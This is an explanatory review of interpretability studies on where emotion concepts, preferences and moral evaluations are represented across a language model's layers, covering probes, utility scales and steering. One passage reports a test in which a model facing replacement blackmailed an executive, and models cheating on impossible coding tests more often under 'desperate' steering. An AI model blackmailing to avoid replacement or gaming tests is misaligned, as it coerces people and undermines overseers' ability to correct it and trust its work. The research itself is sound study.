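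Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, measured how much of the emotion in such stories a classifier can recover from word meanings alone. Anthropic did not release its stories, so Barenholtz used 709 that another model had written to the same instructions, covering 12 emotions. The classifier's only input was the average of the vectors for a story's words, and each word had the same vector in every sentence. It identified the right emotion for 41 to 51 per cent of new stories, compared with 8 per cent for random guessing. A story that can't use the word "afraid" can still use words such as "trembling". Barenholtz points out that the method can't explain the effects of steering, or results in which the wording hardly changes, so those results matter most here.

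### The marriage and the Tylenol

Four of the experiments compare layers directly. Each uses short prompts to a chatbot, and the last position before the reply is the colon after "Assistant". The paper describes depth with words such as "early" and "late" rather than layer numbers.

| Prompt | Early layers | Later layers |
|---|---|---|
| A marriage has been "really hard" or "really good", followed by identical text about an anniversary party | "Happy" scores differ most at "hard" or "good" and barely differ in the identical text | "Happy" scores still differ in the identical text, and differ clearly at the colon |
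| A user feels great after taking 1,000 or 8,000 mg of Tylenol | No clear difference at the digit that changes | "Terrified" scores are higher for the larger dose, above all at the colon |
| A user is or is not feeling some emotion "right now" | Both versions score high at the emotion word, but the scores already differ at "now" | The negated version scores near zero at the emotion word, and the difference appears at the colon |
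| Two people feel different emotions, and the text later mentions each again | Scores are high at the emotion words but low at a later "her" | At "her", the score for that person's emotion rises and the other's stays low |

In the marriage example, any difference between the two versions over their identical text must come from the earlier words through attention, and only the later layers show much difference. That difference may reflect how awkward a party is for a couple in trouble, but it could also be the pleasantness of "good" copied forward, without any evaluation of the party. Replacing the first sentence with one about a hard or good year at work would help distinguish these explanations.

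The Tylenol example is stronger because only one digit changes and the user sounds cheerful in both versions. A high "terrified" score on the user's words therefore can't reflect the user's stated mood. Sofroniew and colleagues interpret it as the model's assessment of the situation. The lack of a difference at the digit itself is not evidence about early layers, because the "8" comes before "mg of Tylenol" and no layer at that position has information about which drug the user took. The useful comparison is at the words that follow, where the difference grows with depth.

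The negation result suggests that early layers respond to more than individual words. By the end of the user's statement, these layers have already started to distinguish feeling an emotion from not feeling it. Later layers make that distinction available at the colon, where the model prepares its reply.

These experiments are consistent with late evaluation, but they don't show that the model represents the facts before it evaluates them. Finding 8,000 mg alarming requires recognising it as an overdose, and working out whom "her" refers to is also a factual task. The early layers may lack the evaluation only because these facts aren't represented there yet either. A probe for whether the dose exceeds the safe limit, trained at the same layers and positions, would help settle this. If the probe succeeded several layers before the "terrified" score rose, the model would be recognising the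 overdose first and evaluating it later. If the two appeared together, evaluation would be part of how the model understands the sentence.

### "Sensory" and "action" representations

Sofroniew and colleagues call the emotion representations in the early-middle layers "sensory" and those in the middle-late layers "action". Sensory representations concern the emotional content of what the model is processing and reflect some of the context. Action representations concern the emotion relevant to the words the model is about to produce.

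The evidence about depth comes from the four experiments in the table, where differences at the colon appeared mainly in later layers. Measurements on eight prompts compare positions in the text instead of layers. In these prompts, the user's emotion should differ from the tone of the reply, as when a user announces a plan to drive all night after 24 hours without sleep. Emotion scores at the colon correlated at 0.87 with scores on the reply, compared with 0.59 for scores at the end of the user's message. The "loving" score rose at the colon in every case, as if the model were preparing a caring reply.

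Choi and Weber (2026), in *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*, asked Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B to name the emotion in Reddit comments that people had already labelled. When a model chose the wrong emotion, its early activations were slightly closer to the human label and its late activations slightly closer to its own answer. This independently supports a shift from representing the input ("sensory") to preparing the output ("action"). But the same shift would probably occur if the models misidentified animals, since late layers have to produce an answer on any subject. The shift is therefore weak evidence that evaluation in particular happens late.

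The Tylenol prompt also shows that the late layers represent more than the emotion of the next few words. After reporting the dose, the user says that the pain is gone and asks for more. But the late layers give a high "terrified" score before the reply begins. They may be storing an assessment that the model will use later.

### Sixty-four activities

Sofroniew and colleagues also tested whether emotion vectors affect the model's choices. They wrote 64 activities in eight categories, including helpful, neutral, aversive and unsafe ones, and asked the model which activity it would prefer in each of the 4,032 ordered pairs. They converted the choices into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players by their wins and losses. Being trusted with something important to someone scored 2,465, formatting data into tables scored 1,374, and helping to defraud elderly people of their savings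 scored 583.

In a separate prompt, the researchers asked the model how it would feel about each activity and measured middle-layer emotion scores on the words describing the activity. An activity's rating correlated at 0.71 with its "blissful" score and at −0.74 with its "hostile" score.

Much of this comes from the contrast between harmful activities and the rest. Without the 16 activities the researchers classed as unsafe or misaligned, the correlations in the published scores are about 0.49 and −0.50. Some activities also fit badly. "Work on something you find genuinely boring" had about the same "blissful" score as working with a human as genuine partners, but its rating was about 1,500 points lower. A word such as "boring" may affect the choice without changing the "blissful" score much.

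To test for a causal effect, the researchers divided the activities into two equal groups and added an emotion vector to the words describing one group, again in the middle layers. "Blissful" raised the steered activities' ratings by 212 points on average, and "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity previously tied with another would be chosen over it 77 per cent of the time after a gain of 212 points, and 15 per cent of the time after a loss of 303. Across all 35 vectors tested, those whose scores had better predicted preference tended to shift the ratings more when added (*r* = 0.85).

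An appendix repeats the correlation and steering tests for "blissful" and "hostile" at different depths. The correlations hardly changed across layers, but steering had a strong effect only in the middle ones, so a probe may detect an emotion at layers where it doesn't influence the choice. The early correlations may come largely from phrases such as "terrorist attack", which show that an activity is undesirable before the model has combined the words. Sofroniew and colleagues suggest that attention heads in the middle layers read the emotion on each option when the model chooses between them. If so, steering the late layers would have little effect because information about the options has already reached the position that produces the answer.

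It is less clear whether steering changed the model's evaluation of the activities or its understanding of them. The researchers asked the model to describe activities while steering it at different strengths, expressed as a fraction of the activations' usual size. When steered toward "blissful" at 0.3, the model still named the crime of defrauding elderly people but called it "a delightful and heartwarming activity". At 0.5, it wrote about brightening someone's day and no longer mentioned fraud.

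The preference experiment used a strength of 0.5, so some of the 212-point gain could have come from the model losing track of what it was choosing. This is also the closest the study comes to showing cognitive penetration, because an added evaluation seems to have changed how the model represented a fact. However, any large enough disturbance might confuse the model and make it lose the content of an option. To show penetration, researchers would need to find that the "blissful" vector makes the fraud look harmless to its victims, that the "hostile" vector makes it look more harmful, and that a random vector of the same size does neither.

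### Why a peak layer is weak evidence of location

Studies often summarise results about depth by naming the layer where a probe works best. *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* (Huang, Kwak and An, 2026) reports best layers for two models that seem to support opposite views of where evaluation happens. The models judged moral scenarios in four written steps. For each step, another language model divided 100 points among five ethical theories, according to how much the reasoning relied on duties, consequences, character or two kinds of agreement between people. The researchers trained a linear probe at every layer to predict this division from the activation at the step's last token. Probes worked best at layer 63 of 81 in Llama-3.3-70B (relative depth 0.78) and layer 17 of 81 in Qwen2.5-72B (0.21).

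The full results hardly support the conclusion that Llama reasons about morality late and Qwen early, because each model's error stayed close to its minimum across a wide range of layers. Huang and colleagues measured error by KL divergence, which is zero when the predicted and actual divisions match and grows as they differ. In Llama, layer 63 had an error of 0.1234 and layer 50 had 0.1241. Overall, 26 of Llama's 81 layers and 14 of Qwen's came within 0.005 of their model's lowest error.

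Huang and colleagues also excluded 23 of Qwen's late layers from their conclusions after probe training failed there, with errors as high as 11.77. Without properly trained probes at those layers, we can't tell whether the information fades late in the network. The probe at layer 1 already achieved about 60 per cent of the improvement that layer 17's probe made over a baseline that used only the step number.

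The probe's success in early layers isn't surprising, since the model had just written its reasoning down. A step that discusses duties probably contains different words from one that discusses consequences. The probe also predicts which ethical theory a passage draws on, and passages that draw on the same theory can reach opposite verdicts. The study therefore shows where value-relevant content is readable, but gives little evidence about where the model judges an act good or bad.

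The layer where a probe is most accurate is weak evidence of where a network holds a distinction, even when every probe trains properly. One reason is that some layer will always score highest, even if only by chance. Suppose 80 layers hold a distinction equally well, and each probe's measured accuracy varies around the true value with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. If the errors were independent, the highest measured accuracy would exceed the true value by almost 5 points on average. In practice, researchers test every layer on the same sentences, so the errors are correlated and the typical excess is smaller.

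The residual stream makes probe results hard to interpret, even with more data. It carries forward what earlier layers wrote, so probe performance can peak long after the information first appears. Performance can then fall because later layers have rearranged the information, or added so much else that it is harder to decode with a linear probe. A fall therefore doesn't show that the network has stopped using the information.

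Choi and Weber's results show that a peak in accuracy can mean little on its own. Emotions were easiest to distinguish at layer 20 of 42 in Gemma-2-9B and layer 27 of 32 in Mistral-7B. But Gemma's average accuracy exceeded 90 per cent at every layer, so its peak was only a small improvement. Mistral's accuracy rose from about 55 to 89 per cent, and that rise is more informative than the layer where it ended. Choi and Weber later steered a larger model at the three layers where accuracy had risen fastest, because a single best layer could be "one lucky spike".

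A better guide is the depth at which a probe first beats the lexical floor and continues to beat it at later layers. Researchers should report this depth with its uncertainty and repeat the measurement on different sentences. If the depth shifts from the first third of the network to the last third when the sentences change, the property has no stable location that a probe can find.

### Emotion concepts as evidence about values

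Of these findings, the Tylenol result best supports the late picture, because the assessment depends on context and becomes stronger with depth. The early responses to "good" and "hard" support only the weakest version of the spread picture, in which the first layers register how pleasant a word is. The preference experiment better fits a mixture of the two, because emotion is readable at every depth but the model's choice seems to depend on it mainly in the middle layers.

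How much this reveals about the model's values depends on whose emotions the vectors represent. The same vectors respond to the emotions of the user, the assistant and fictional characters. In dialogues, Sofroniew and colleagues found one set of directions for the current speaker's emotion and another, almost at right angles to the first, for the other speaker's. Replacing "Human" and "Assistant" with other names made little difference. A high "delighted" score could therefore reflect the satisfaction of the villain who bribed the nurse rather than the model's own evaluation.

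The vectors are also short-lived, tracking the emotion that matters to the current phrase or the next one. The researchers found no convincing sign of a lasting emotional state for any character. A value is normally more stable, since someone who values honesty still values it while thinking about something else. The model could recall earlier emotions through attention when it needs them, but that would need separate evidence. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) makes a similar distinction about emotions, stating that the strongest current evidence concerns emotion concepts and not complete artificial emotions.

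Emotion vectors affect morally important behaviour. In one test, an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 played an AI assistant at a fictional company that learns it is about to be replaced and that the executive in charge is having an affair. The model blackmailed the executive in 22 per cent of runs. Adding a small amount of the "desperate" vector raised this to 72 per cent, and adding "calm" reduced it to zero. In programming tasks with tests that no honest solution could pass, the rate of cheating rose from about 5 per cent with "desperate" strongly suppressed to about 70 per cent with it strongly added.

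But the "desperate" vector could change what the model does under pressure without changing its evaluation of blackmail, just as a desperate person may steal while still believing that theft is wrong. Adding either the "happy" or the "sad" vector made blackmail less common, so the effect doesn't depend only on whether the emotion is positive or negative. Suppressing "nervous" made the model blackmail more often and sometimes argue that blackmail was ethically justified, which suggests that its evaluation had changed, or at least the evaluation it wrote down.

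Emotion concepts are thus good evidence that a model represents evaluations from many points of view and that some of these representations affect its choices, but weaker evidence about which evaluations are the model's own. The four cases of the nurse and the painkiller would make a useful test. If a score such as "outraged" rose at the end of the sentence both when the nurse withheld a helpful drug and when she gave a harmful one, it would be tracking the moral verdict. If it rose whenever the patient suffered, even when the nurse had done nothing wrong, it would be tracking the patient's distress.

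## Where do a model's own preferences appear?

To find out which evaluations are a model's own, researchers can start from its choices. They have the model choose between many pairs of options, work out a score for each option that accounts for the choices, and look for activations in the network that match the scores.

### From choices to a scale

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave 23 language models pairs of short descriptions, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and asked which state of the world they would prefer. They put each question in both orders so that a habit of picking the first option would cancel out. The largest models' preferences were fairly consistent. They formed a cycle (A over B, B over C and C over A) in fewer than 1 per cent of random triples.

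To turn such choices into numbers, Mazeika and colleagues assumed that an option's value varies a little from one occasion to the next, following a bell curve with mean *μ* and variance *σ*². The probability of choosing *x* over *y* is then

P(*x* over *y*) = Φ( (*μ*ₓ − *μ*ᵧ) / √(*σ*ₓ² + *σ*ᵧ²) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts any difference into a probability between 0 and 1. A computer searches for the values of *μ* and *σ* that best fit the observed choices, and the *μ* values are the options' utilities.

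Suppose a model can solve an equation, draw up a hospital rota or forge a prescription for painkillers, and suppose the square root equals 1 for every pair. The model picks the equation over the rota 69 per cent of the time, and the rota over the forgery 84 per cent of the time. Since Φ(0.5) = 0.69 and Φ(1) = 0.84, the equation's utility is 0.5 above the rota's, and the forgery's is 1 below the rota's. Only differences matter, so we can set the rota's utility to 0, the equation's to 0.5 and the forgery's to −1. The model should then pick the equation over the forgery 93 per cent of the time, since Φ(1.5) = 0.93. If it does so only 40 per cent of the time, no three utilities will fit its choices well.

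If a preference scale fits a model's choices, the model chooses consistently when asked, but it may not work harder for what it ranks highly. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* tested whether it does.

*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted 28 such scales, and each predicted more than 85 per cent of the choices left out of the fit. The models then wrote entries for a competition whose sponsor would fund an outcome they had ranked high or low. The paper reports a gap between the fitted utilities and this behaviour. The studies below therefore address a narrower question than what a model would strive for, namely what drives its choice between options.

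### Reading utilities from activations

Gilg and colleagues applied the method to 6,000 tasks, including real requests to ChatGPT, competition mathematics and harmful requests. Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B had to pick one of two tasks and carry it out. The researchers fitted a linear probe to the utilities of 4,000 tasks, used 1,000 more to tune it, and tested it on the last 1,000.

The probe's input was the activation from a prompt that contained only one task, so the model was not choosing between tasks. The researchers took this activation at the token that closes the user's message in Gemma and at the last token before the reply in Qwen. The probe's predictions correlated with the measured utilities at 0.87 in Gemma and 0.94 in Qwen. On topics left out of the probe's training, the correlations were 0.83 in Gemma and 0.87 in Qwen.

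Gemma prefers mathematics and avoids harmful requests, so a task's subject alone predicts a good deal about Gemma's preference for it. Gilg and colleagues therefore trained a rival probe on the output of a text encoder, a separate network that summarises a text's content as a vector. The probes on both models predicted preferences better than the rival did, and the gap was larger on unfamiliar topics. The encoder is a stricter baseline than a lexical one, and may be too strict, since a network trained on human text may itself represent some evaluation.

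In Gemma, the probe already reached a correlation of about 0.6 at layer 2 of 62. Its accuracy then rose smoothly, with no single layer at which preference appeared, before levelling off between layers 26 and 35 and slowly declining.

The result at layer 2 is weak evidence that evaluation happens throughout the network. The comparison with the encoder used only the best layers, so the early probe may not beat the encoder, or even a predictor based on word counts. A probe that responds to words like "equation" and "bribe" would do quite well on these tasks. The directions found in layers 2 to 17 are also nearly at right angles to those from layer 29 onwards, and early probes predict poorly from late activations. Gemma might store one evaluation along different directions at different depths, or it might equally hold topic information early and something closer to preference later.

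### The same task under an evil persona

A representation of preference, unlike one of content, should change when the model takes on a persona with different preferences. Gilg and colleagues told Gemma that it was Damien Kross, a man who enjoys other people's suffering. They paired each of 500 harmful requests with a harmless request on the same topic, added a compliant reply to each request, and recorded the probe's output at the end of the reply.

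| | Gemma's probe | Text encoder |
|---|---|---|
| No persona | −4.52 | −3.23 |
| Evil persona | +1.15 | −1.01 |

Each number is the harmful tasks' score minus the harmless tasks' score. In Gemma, the persona with cruel tastes reversed the sign of this difference, although the tasks were the same. The encoder received the same conversations, including the persona prompt, and still scored the harmful tasks lower, which suggests that Gemma's probe was not just responding to the prompt's wording. A different persona, without cruel tastes, narrowed Gemma's gap but did not reverse it.

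This clean reversal occurred only in Gemma, and only at the end of the reply. At the end of the user's message, and at both positions in Qwen, the gap shrank towards zero without crossing it. The encoder's scores can also reverse, as they did for true and false statements when the prompt required lies. A finer test by Gilg and colleagues worked in both models. They changed one sentence in a ten-sentence biography to make the character either fascinated or bored by a subject. Out of 50 tasks, the probe favoured the matching one most in 36 of 40 comparisons in Gemma and 26 of 28 in Qwen. Both versions of the biography name the subject, so topic matching alone can't explain this.

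The model's own preference then has to be that of the character it is currently playing. A villain's satisfaction affects Gemma's choices when Gemma plays him, but shouldn't when Gemma only reads about him. Some of the machinery seems to be shared between characters. The ordinary assistant's utilities correlated negatively with Kross's (−0.15), yet the probe trained on the assistant predicted Kross's utilities at +0.24 from Gemma's activations while playing him. But a probe trained on the ordinary Qwen was useless (−0.10) after researchers fine-tuned the model into a sadist, so the sharing has limits.

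The swing from 1 to 99 per cent under steering shows that the direction can control Gemma's choices, while a random direction had no effect. But Gemma doesn't depend on the direction, because 98 to 99 per cent of choices stayed the same when Gilg and colleagues deleted it from the activations. The preference is probably spread over several directions. In Qwen, the probe was more accurate but steering hardly worked. In a pilot with ten pairs, the largest shift was 6 percentage points at a strength similar to the one used in Gemma, and 17 points with steering up to 40 times as strong.

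### Late in the network and late in the text

Gemma's probe did best at layer 32, in the middle of the network, but the token it read comes at the end of the prompt. A token gets more processing with each layer, but its position determines which words are available to it. At the token that closes the message, even the first layer can use every word, though only in raw form.

If a probe finds a dislike of the task "Forge a prescription for painkillers" in a late layer at the prompt's final token, the preference appears late in both layer and position. It may have formed there, or it may have formed at layer 10 of "painkillers" and been copied forward by attention. A probe at the end of the prompt can't distinguish the two cases.

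*When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) uses a better design for this purpose. It trains probes at each option of a multiple-choice question, and also before the final answer, to test whether a model represents an option as correct while it is still processing the list. The same design would work for preferences.

Gilg and colleagues studied this with activation patching. They showed Gemma two tasks in both orders and copied the activation at the closing token from one run into the other. Copying it at any single layer up to 24 almost never changed the choice, presumably because later layers recomputed the choice from the tasks' own tokens. Copying it at a layer between 28 and 34 changed more than half of the choices. The effect disappeared from layer 35 onward because the model had already passed the choice to later tokens.

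Steering on the tasks' own tokens, by contrast, worked mainly between layers 17 and 26. Gemma most likely represents how appealing each task is on that task's tokens, then makes the choice at the closing token, at a relative depth of roughly 0.4 to 0.55. The choice comes late in the text but midway through the network, and the evaluations behind it probably come earlier in both.

Some of the information in the closing token is just a task's position. When the researchers copied all layers at once, the choice changed in 84 per cent of cases with the same two tasks, and still in 31 per cent when they had replaced both tasks with unrelated ones. In that 31 per cent, the copied activation seems to have encoded "take the second task", regardless of what that task was.

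### Zones with a hidden valence

Gemma's input showed what it was choosing between, but Berg and Kaiser removed every visible reason to prefer one option. Without steering, a model first wrote six short descriptions of each of two places with meaningless names, such as Zone W6 and Zone H0. The researchers then ran the transcript through the model again, adding their valence vector only while it processed the passages about one zone. They turned the steering off before asking the model to choose where to continue.

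The words were identical in every condition, but steering changed the values the model stored for them. For each token and layer, a transformer keeps these values in a key-value cache, which attention uses when processing later tokens.

Berg and Kaiser measured preference as the log odds of choosing the steered zone. In one session with OLMo-2-32B, the model favoured that zone by 1.78 without steering, or about 6 to 1. With positive steering the figure was 3.53, or about 34 to 1, so the hidden trace multiplied the odds by almost six. Across 160 sessions, the effect grew with the amount of steering and reversed with negative steering. Random directions of the same size had much smaller effects. The pattern was robust in five of the seven models tested.

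Several checks suggest that valence itself caused the effect. The effect reversed when the question was which zone to avoid. In the five models that showed the effect, vectors for other contrasts, such as indoor versus outdoor, moved choices less. Most models could still repeat the passages word for word, so the steering seems to have changed how they valued the zone without erasing information about it.

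In a separate experiment, OLMo-2-32B could use a tool to remove steering, but had not been told what the steering was. It used the tool on about 35 per cent of turns under full negative steering and 21 per cent at half strength, compared with 7 per cent for random directions and 4 to 5 per cent for positive steering.

It is less clear that the model was acting on a state of its own. In some sessions, the passages described a visit by someone named Maya. Steering the model during her visits shifted its choice about as much as steering it during its own, with the ratio of the two effects between 0.99 and 1.08 in the three models tested. The models apparently associated the valence with the zone, regardless of who had visited.

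The base model showed almost none of the effect, even though it already had the valence vector. Vectors computed at each stage of OLMo's training were almost identical, with cosine similarities above 0.995. Preference training seems to have connected an existing evaluation to choice. An earlier write-up of the Gemma research, *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, fits this account. Activations from the base version of Gemma predicted the finished assistant's utilities on unfamiliar topics at 0.63, compared with 0.82 for the assistant's own activations and 0.35 for a small text encoder. The largest gains over the base model were on subjects that post-training concentrates on, including harmful requests and coding.

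Berg and Kaiser steered each model at its middle layer, which ranged from layer 16 of 32 in the shallowest model to layer 32 of 64 in the deepest. Everything below that layer was the same in all conditions, so the effect must have run through the upper half of the network. The choice of layer might also explain why Gemma-3-27B was one of the two models without a robust effect, since they steered it at layer 31, above the range where Gilg and colleagues found that steering worked best. But Gemma also responded strongly to random directions, which would have masked an effect of valence.

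### Moral, grammatical and economic good

A direction that predicts preference may track something broader than preference. Gilg and colleagues' probe, trained only on tasks, also separated true statements from false ones. In *Value Entanglement*, Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026) asked whether models distinguish different kinds of good. They wrote 17 actions, from donating a kidney to selling fake cancer drugs, in four versions each, with increasingly many grammatical errors. In another set, they paired each action with a cheap or an expensive object, such as a watch on a nurse's wrist.

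People's moral and grammatical ratings were almost unrelated (*r* = 0.05), but the correlation was 0.46 in Qwen2.5-7B and 0.40 in Gemma-3-27B. The influence ran mostly from morality to grammar. Qwen rated a faultless sentence about abandoning children at a rest stop −3.77 for grammar, on a scale from −10 to 10, but grammatical errors hardly affected its moral ratings. Large closed models did not confuse morality with grammar.

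Cho and colleagues then computed a moral, a grammatical and an economic direction at every layer of several open models and measured where each sentence fell along them. In three models for which they published full results, the moral direction did not reliably separate good acts from bad at layers 6 to 9. It separated them strongly by layer 15 of 28 in Qwen2.5-7B, layer 16 of 42 in Gemma-2-9B and layer 14 of 40 in Mistral-Small-24B. This suggests that moral evaluation arises between a third and halfway through the network, although a poorly estimated early direction would give the same result.

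The overlap between moral and economic value changed sign with depth:

| Model | Early correlation | Later correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.37 (layer 9) | −0.80 (layer 17) |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.25 (layer 1) | −0.47 (layer 23) |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 0.33 (layer 11) | −0.56 (layer 20) |

So an early overlap doesn't predict what later layers do. The later correlations don't explain the models' answers either, because all three models rated objects as more valuable when they appeared beside good deeds. With only 17 actions, accidental differences in wording could also produce some of these correlations. At layer 2 of Qwen2.5-7B, the grammatical direction separated good actions from bad ones better than the moral direction did, which looks like such an accident.

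Cho and colleagues tested for a causal effect by reversing the moral component of the activations at one layer at a time. This replaces an activation *x* with *x* − 2(*x* · *v*)*v*, where *v* is a moral direction of length 1. In the middle layers of Qwen2.5-7B, the reversal made the grammar ratings more accurate and raised the correlation between price ratings and real prices from 0.20 to as much as 0.55. Moral information had evidently interfered with both kinds of rating. But removing the component instead of reversing it gave unreliable results, and reversing it may cancel a bias that also reaches the ratings through other paths.

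Base models also mixed the kinds of good, so pre-training alone can cause the mixing. Later training can change the pattern considerably. In Mistral, the correlations for the base version and the version with later training differed by more than 1 at some layers, so they must have had opposite signs there.

### Preferences in the first third of the network

The tests that made the later probe convincing did not cover the layer 2 correlation in Gemma. Gilg and colleagues measured the change of sign at layer 32, and their comparison of seven personas began at layer 25. Because the persona prompt comes before the task, even a probe at layer 5 could in principle score a forged prescription differently when Gemma plays Kross. Researchers could repeat the test at every layer, on the last token of the task. If the early score stayed low while Kross chose the forgery, the early probe would be tracking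 the task's content rather than Kross's preferences.

The range in which steering worked begins at layer 17, a relative depth of 0.27, so later layers can use a preference signal added there, but Gemma may not produce one that early by itself. Nobody has yet reported the zone experiment for valence with an early injection. It would need a vector computed at the same early layer, because the layers that receive it might not be able to use one taken from the middle of the network.

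## What does steering at different depths show?

Gilg and colleagues could control Gemma's choices by steering on the tasks' own tokens, but mainly between layers 17 and 26. A layer sweep, in which researchers steer at one layer after another and record the effect, only shows where steering works, which may not be where the model's preferences are located. Whether steering works at a given layer depends on the vector, its size, the tokens it is applied to and how later layers process it.

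### Computing and scaling the vector

The most common recipe is contrastive activation addition. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, used it to steer seven behaviours, including refusal and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). It starts with questions that each have two opposite answers, one showing the behaviour and one not. The researcher runs the model on each question twice, once with each answer attached, and records the activation at the answer. The steering vector for layer *l* is the average difference over *N* questions:

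*v*(*l*) = (1/*N*) Σᵢ [*h*ᵢ⁺(*l*) − *h*ᵢ⁻(*l*)]

Here *h*⁺ comes from the text that shows the behaviour and *h*⁻ from the text that doesn't. Suppose activations had only two dimensions. If one question gives *h*⁺ = (3, 4) and *h*⁻ = (1, 3), the difference is (2, 1). If another gives *h*⁺ = (5, 0) and *h*⁻ = (3, 1), the difference is (2, −1). The average is (2, 0), which keeps what the two differences have in common and cancels the rest.

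To steer, the researcher adds *αv* to the activation *x* at that layer for every chosen token, where *α* sets the strength and sign of the change.

The right value of *α* depends on the layer. Each block of a transformer rescales the stream to a standard size before using it, so a push matters in proportion to the activation it joins. A vector of length 5 is half as long as an activation of length 10, but only a twentieth as long as one of length 100. Activations usually grow with depth, as they did in OLMo-2 1B, so a sweep that added the same length everywhere would push the early layers much harder. Raj therefore reports the relative strength

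*η* = length of *αv* / typical length of the activations at that layer

### Middle layers for behaviours, late layers for single words

Raj first tried every layer of four models with *α* = 1 and *α* = −1, then tested more strengths in the nine layers around the best one. These were the layers where steering changed the models' answers most:

| Model | Number of layers | Best layers, depending on the behaviour | Relative depth |
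|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 32 | 11–13 | 0.35–0.42 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 12–16 | 0.39–0.52 |
| Mistral 7B | 32 | 13–15 | 0.42–0.48 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 28 | 17–19 | 0.63–0.70 |

On new questions, the selected vectors raised the probability of the intended answer by 12 percentage points on average, while random vectors of the same length had almost no effect.

The sweep did not hold relative strength constant across layers, so some of the differences between layers could come from stronger steering. In a separate test, Raj fixed *η* at 0.20 and measured how strongly steering one behaviour affected the others. Of the seven relative depths tested between 0.25 and 0.75, this side effect peaked at about 0.42, where it was at least twice as large as at any other. Middle layers therefore seem more sensitive even when relative strength is equal.

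Raj started steering only where the answer begins, so the sweep could not change how the model processed the question and does not test whether values affect perception. It shows at what depth the model turns a question into an answer. In the Llama and Mistral models, that depth is close to where Gemma-3-27B chose between tasks (0.4 to 0.55).

Many researchers steer in the middle layers by default. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) uses layer 40 partly because that leaves half the network to act on the steering.

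Steering at the middle layer, the default, can fail completely. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, Billa (2026) tried to make two small models answer "Paris" where the right answer was "London". In Gemma-2-2B, which has 26 layers, steering at layer 13 changed nothing, but steering at layer 22 made the model complete "Big Ben is located in" with "the heart of Paris, France". In OLMo-2-1B-Instruct, which has 16 layers, steering failed at layer 8 and worked at layer 13.

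Billa predicts which layers are good for steering by applying the model's output matrix to the activations of every layer. This matrix normally converts only the last layer's activations into scores for the next token. A concept's readability at a layer is the share of prompts for which the right word gets the highest score there. For five kinds of question, such as capitals and simple sums, readability in Gemma-2-2B was zero up to layer 15 and rose sharply between layers 18 and 24. Steering worked best where readability was high, partly because both increase with depth, but a correlation of 0.51 remained after Billa controlled for layer number.

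The probe, a trained classifier, was a poorer guide to where steering would work. It was more than 93 per cent accurate at every layer, yet steering in the early layers had no effect. In a task that involved continuing sequences such as the days of the week, steering at the probe's best layer raised the probability of the target word by 0.4 percentage points, compared with 35 points at the best layer for steering.

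Billa's result for late layers and Raj's result for middle layers are probably compatible, because the two experiments measured different effects of steering. Billa measured the probability of one fixed word, such as "Paris". Steering can work just before the output in that case, since it only has to raise that word's score. Raj measured whether the model chose the answer that showed a behaviour, such as sycophancy, whichever letter or word stood for that answer in each question. This steering has to happen earlier, before the model has settled on an answer.

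Billa also compared 24 concepts, each defined by a pair of opposite words. More readable concepts were easier to steer, with correlations of 0.86 to 0.91 in five models. Evaluative concepts were hard to steer. In Gemma-2-2B, steering between "Europe" and "Asia" moved the probability of the target word by up to 20 percentage points, but steering between "positive" and "negative" moved it by 2 points and between "dangerous" and "safe" by 0.1. The "dangerous" and "safe" pair had a readability of zero at every layer, meaning the model never ranked the right word first. A small model could fail to do that even if it represented danger well enough to use it in other ways. So readability predicts how well steering controls a word, but it may miss an evaluation that affects the model's behaviour without being close to any particular word.

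### Layers differ by concept

Robertson, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* that many reported failures of steering are failures to find the right layer and strength. They studied 20 concepts, such as apathy and a habit of describing everything in terms of cooking, in three models with 2 to 70 billion parameters. For each concept, they recorded 500 activation differences between contrasting prompts at every layer and measured how closely the directions of these differences agreed. Steering was more likely to work well at layers with high agreement, measured at the last token of the prompt. These layers varied by concept.

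When Robertson and colleagues limited an automatic search to the 15 layers with the highest agreement, it needed 8.2 trials on average, instead of 13.7, to get within 5 per cent of the best result it found. This limit noticeably worsened the result in 8 of the 60 combinations of model and concept.

Some concepts remained hard to steer because their direction changed with the question. Averaging these directions gives a vector that fits no question well. Moral concepts may often have this problem. If a model represents both harm to a patient and harm to an investor, but along different directions, a single "harm" vector will work poorly at every layer.

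The effect of steering along sparse autoencoder features varies with depth in a similar way. *Look Before You Steer* (Khan, Channawar and colleagues, 2026) measured the smallest push along each feature that made a model refuse 10 percentage points more often. In Gemma-2-9B, no strength tested had this effect for 3 per cent of features at a relative depth of 0.48 and 46 per cent at 0.86. This is only tentative evidence that steering works better in the middle layers, because the study used the same range of strengths at both depths. If activations were larger at the deeper layer, every push was relatively weaker there. The study also tested no layer in the first third of any network.

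In steering experiments, features whose directions lie close to many others generally needed a smaller push to change the model's behaviour. This is probably because a push of strength *α* along one feature also moves a neighbour by about *αc*, where *c* is the cosine similarity between them. With *α* = 10 and *c* = 0.4, the neighbour moves by 4. Steering a feature labelled "cruelty" could therefore change behaviour partly through neighbouring features that represent danger or anger.

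### Why early success doesn't show early values

Suppose a researcher adds a push *p* after layer 5. After layer 20, the steered stream differs from the ordinary one by

*p* + *c*₆ + *c*₇ + … + *c*₂₀

where *c*₆ is the change that the push causes in the output of layer 6, and so on. If layers 6 to 20 ignore the push, all these changes are zero, and layer 21 receives exactly what it would have received from a push at layer 20. Steering at layer 5 could then reverse the model's moral verdicts even if no layer before 21 had anything to do with morality.

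The depth at which steering stops working is more informative. If steering works after layer 20 but equivalent steering fails after layer 22, then layer 21 or 22 probably uses the steered signal. Similarly, steering on Gemma's task tokens loses its effect after layer 26, which suggests that information about the tasks has mostly moved to other tokens by then. The cutoff shows where the network uses a signal, which may be many layers after the signal was first computed.

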